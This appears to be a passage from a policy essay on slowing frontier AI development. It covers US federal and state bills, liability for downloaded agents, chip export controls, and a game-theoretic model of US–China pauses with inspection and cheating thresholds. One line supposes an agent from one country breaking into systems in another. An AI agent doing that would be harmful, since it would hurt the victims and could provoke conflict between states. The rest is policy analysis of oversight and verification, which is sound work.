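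*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Those audits could provide the evidence needed for a speed limit, but they would not slow anyone down by themselves.

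In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. When the new Congress meets in January, most Senate bills will still need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto will take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the grounds that China might catch up. Any binding limit on speed would therefore need Republican votes and probably his signature.

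States could act sooner. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents. He opposes a three-year federal override of state AI laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned at the same event that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some services out of a state. Amodei argues that a federal law should set minimum safety rules that states can exceed.

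### Governing an agent that someone has downloaded

Suppose a hospital downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own servers to process referrals. Z.ai, its developer, cannot see what the agent does or switch it off. But regulators can easily find the hospital, and a law could require it to approve the agent's important actions, keep logs and report accidents, whether the model is open or closed. Such a law would reduce accidents at organisations that obey it, but would not stop a criminal from misusing the same model.

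Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with safety regulations. When someone sues over a closed agent, a court can divide liability between the developer and the organisation that deployed it. With a downloaded agent, the user may have removed the safeguards and the developer may have no assets in the country, so the deployer could have to pay for most of the damage. That would give a careful hospital a reason to choose a supplier that shares liability, but it would do less to deter a startup that could not pay a large claim anyway. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but agrees with Amodei that it cannot ensure safety alone.

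A government could also regulate hosting companies, because most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent servers. It could require hosts to identify customers, look for signs of attacks and cut off offenders. Such a rule would not cover gpt-oss-20b running on a laptop, and customers could move to a host in another country. As open models become more efficient, the rule would cover a smaller share of their use.

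Agents also depend on websites and payment services that other companies run. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a merchant check an agent's cryptographic signature before accepting an order. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity the next month over an agent that shopped on Amazon's site. A law could require such a signature for purchases or bank transfers, whether the agent's model was open or closed. But this wouldn't stop an agent from writing malicious code, and an agent that operates an ordinary browser may pass for a person. Whoever issued the signatures could also exclude competitors.

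Controls on computing power apply at an earlier stage, because developers need chips to train new agents and users need them to run the largest ones. The United States has both loosened and tightened its controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped that month and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

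Lawmakers from both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking machines. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, the Senate version gives Washington 150 days, extendable once by 90, before it must act against allies that have not matched American rules. The EU and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the leading supplier of these machines, both object. Their cooperation matters because Washington cannot cancel a Dutch export licence. None of these controls would affect a model that already runs on chips its user owns.

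### How long an agreement between countries could hold

The foreign-rivals objection applies even to a perfect domestic law, because if the United States slows all its developers, China may overtake them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model of racing labs to two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

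If the leader halts, there is less and less left to learn from it. With constant research speeds, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion contributes about four times as much as own research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lag. In Gan's full example, the leader can therefore stop for 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

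In this example, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the global probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. The agreement adds little in the first year, but it lets the pause continue, and after 24 months the probability is 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes the transition to AI that surpasses human scientists. If the follower's own transition remains dangerous after the leader finishes, the probability after a joint 24-month pause is still 79%.

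A long pause also gets harder to police. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret programme that starts later can run faster. The visible gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years, leaving less time to react.

Gan calculates when monitoring stops being worth its cost. Each country values continued cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If inspections produce m findings a month on average and a country has w months in which to respond, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

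m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1)] ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w.

At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because a country that gets caught loses the benefits of cooperation. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. So at Gan's assumed monitoring cost, cooperation becomes unworkable 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time falls below 6.9 months.

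| Change to the example | Month in which cooperation stops being workable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never workable |

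Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are invented, and the dates depend heavily on them. With a 75% risk from full-speed development, cooperation works only from month 6.1, when the leader's threat to restart becomes believable, until month 10.4. With a 25% risk, it lasts for 0.1 months at the original monitoring cost. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive, even though the cheating follower would still complete the transition after the leader. The general result that more computing power means less warning is more reliable than any date. A treaty that also limited the number of chips would therefore slow or stop the loss of warning time.

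### Relying on a lead or pausing first

Amodei rejects a halt and would use America's lead over China to gain time for safety work. To protect that lead, he wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, end China's remote access to data centres, guard model weights and algorithmic secrets, and act against distillation. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

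Gan's model supports widening the lead and gives some guidance on how. When the leader takes the longest pause it can without being overtaken, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lowers the probability of catastrophe from 29% to 24%, while halving diffusion lowers it to 18%. Better security and limits on distillation might therefore gain more time than chip controls, although Gan does not model what either would cost. Publishing open weights undermines both the lead and the pause because it gives followers the finished model to study.

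The same model gives a reason for caution about Amodei's waiting period. A rule that makes a country's researchers use older models lowers the risk from its own developers, but raises global risk from 80% to 87% if the follower keeps racing. Most of the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up then. Global risk falls to 41% if the leader instead spreads the slowdown over the whole period, putting a steady 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety. Gan's rule differs from Amodei's, so these figures don't show what a wait of 60 to 90 days would do, but they suggest that a country that slows its own developers also needs a plan for foreign ones.

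Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would instead pause first and then negotiate, because they expect safety work to take far longer than the American lead. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down.

In Gan's example, a country that paused before negotiating would have at most 12 months to reach a deal. China could use the talks to catch up, weakening the American position each month. But a country that keeps racing while it proposes a pause may not persuade anyone. In the group's Plan A scenario, as Gan describes it, the two countries agree in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and all training takes place in audited clusters. A five-year pause is about three times as long as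 cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so either inspections would have to be much cheaper than he assumes or the agreement would have to restrict the growth of computing power.

The two sides disagree most about how long safety work will take. A protected lead might provide enough time without China's consent if the work takes a year, but no plausible lead would be long enough if it takes a decade.

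### The US–China dialogue

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but about less than either plan would need. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after a September summit, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out its aims before the next summit, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The two countries would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and open a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents.

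Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

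Of these measures, only the understanding on military decisions directly concerns autonomy, and it does not cover the agents that companies sell. Neither leader announced a limit on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres. If an agent from one country broke into systems in the other, a prompt warning through a channel for reporting incidents might keep the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. But each government would decide what to report, so the channel would not replace the inspectors that a pause would need to find undeclared training runs.
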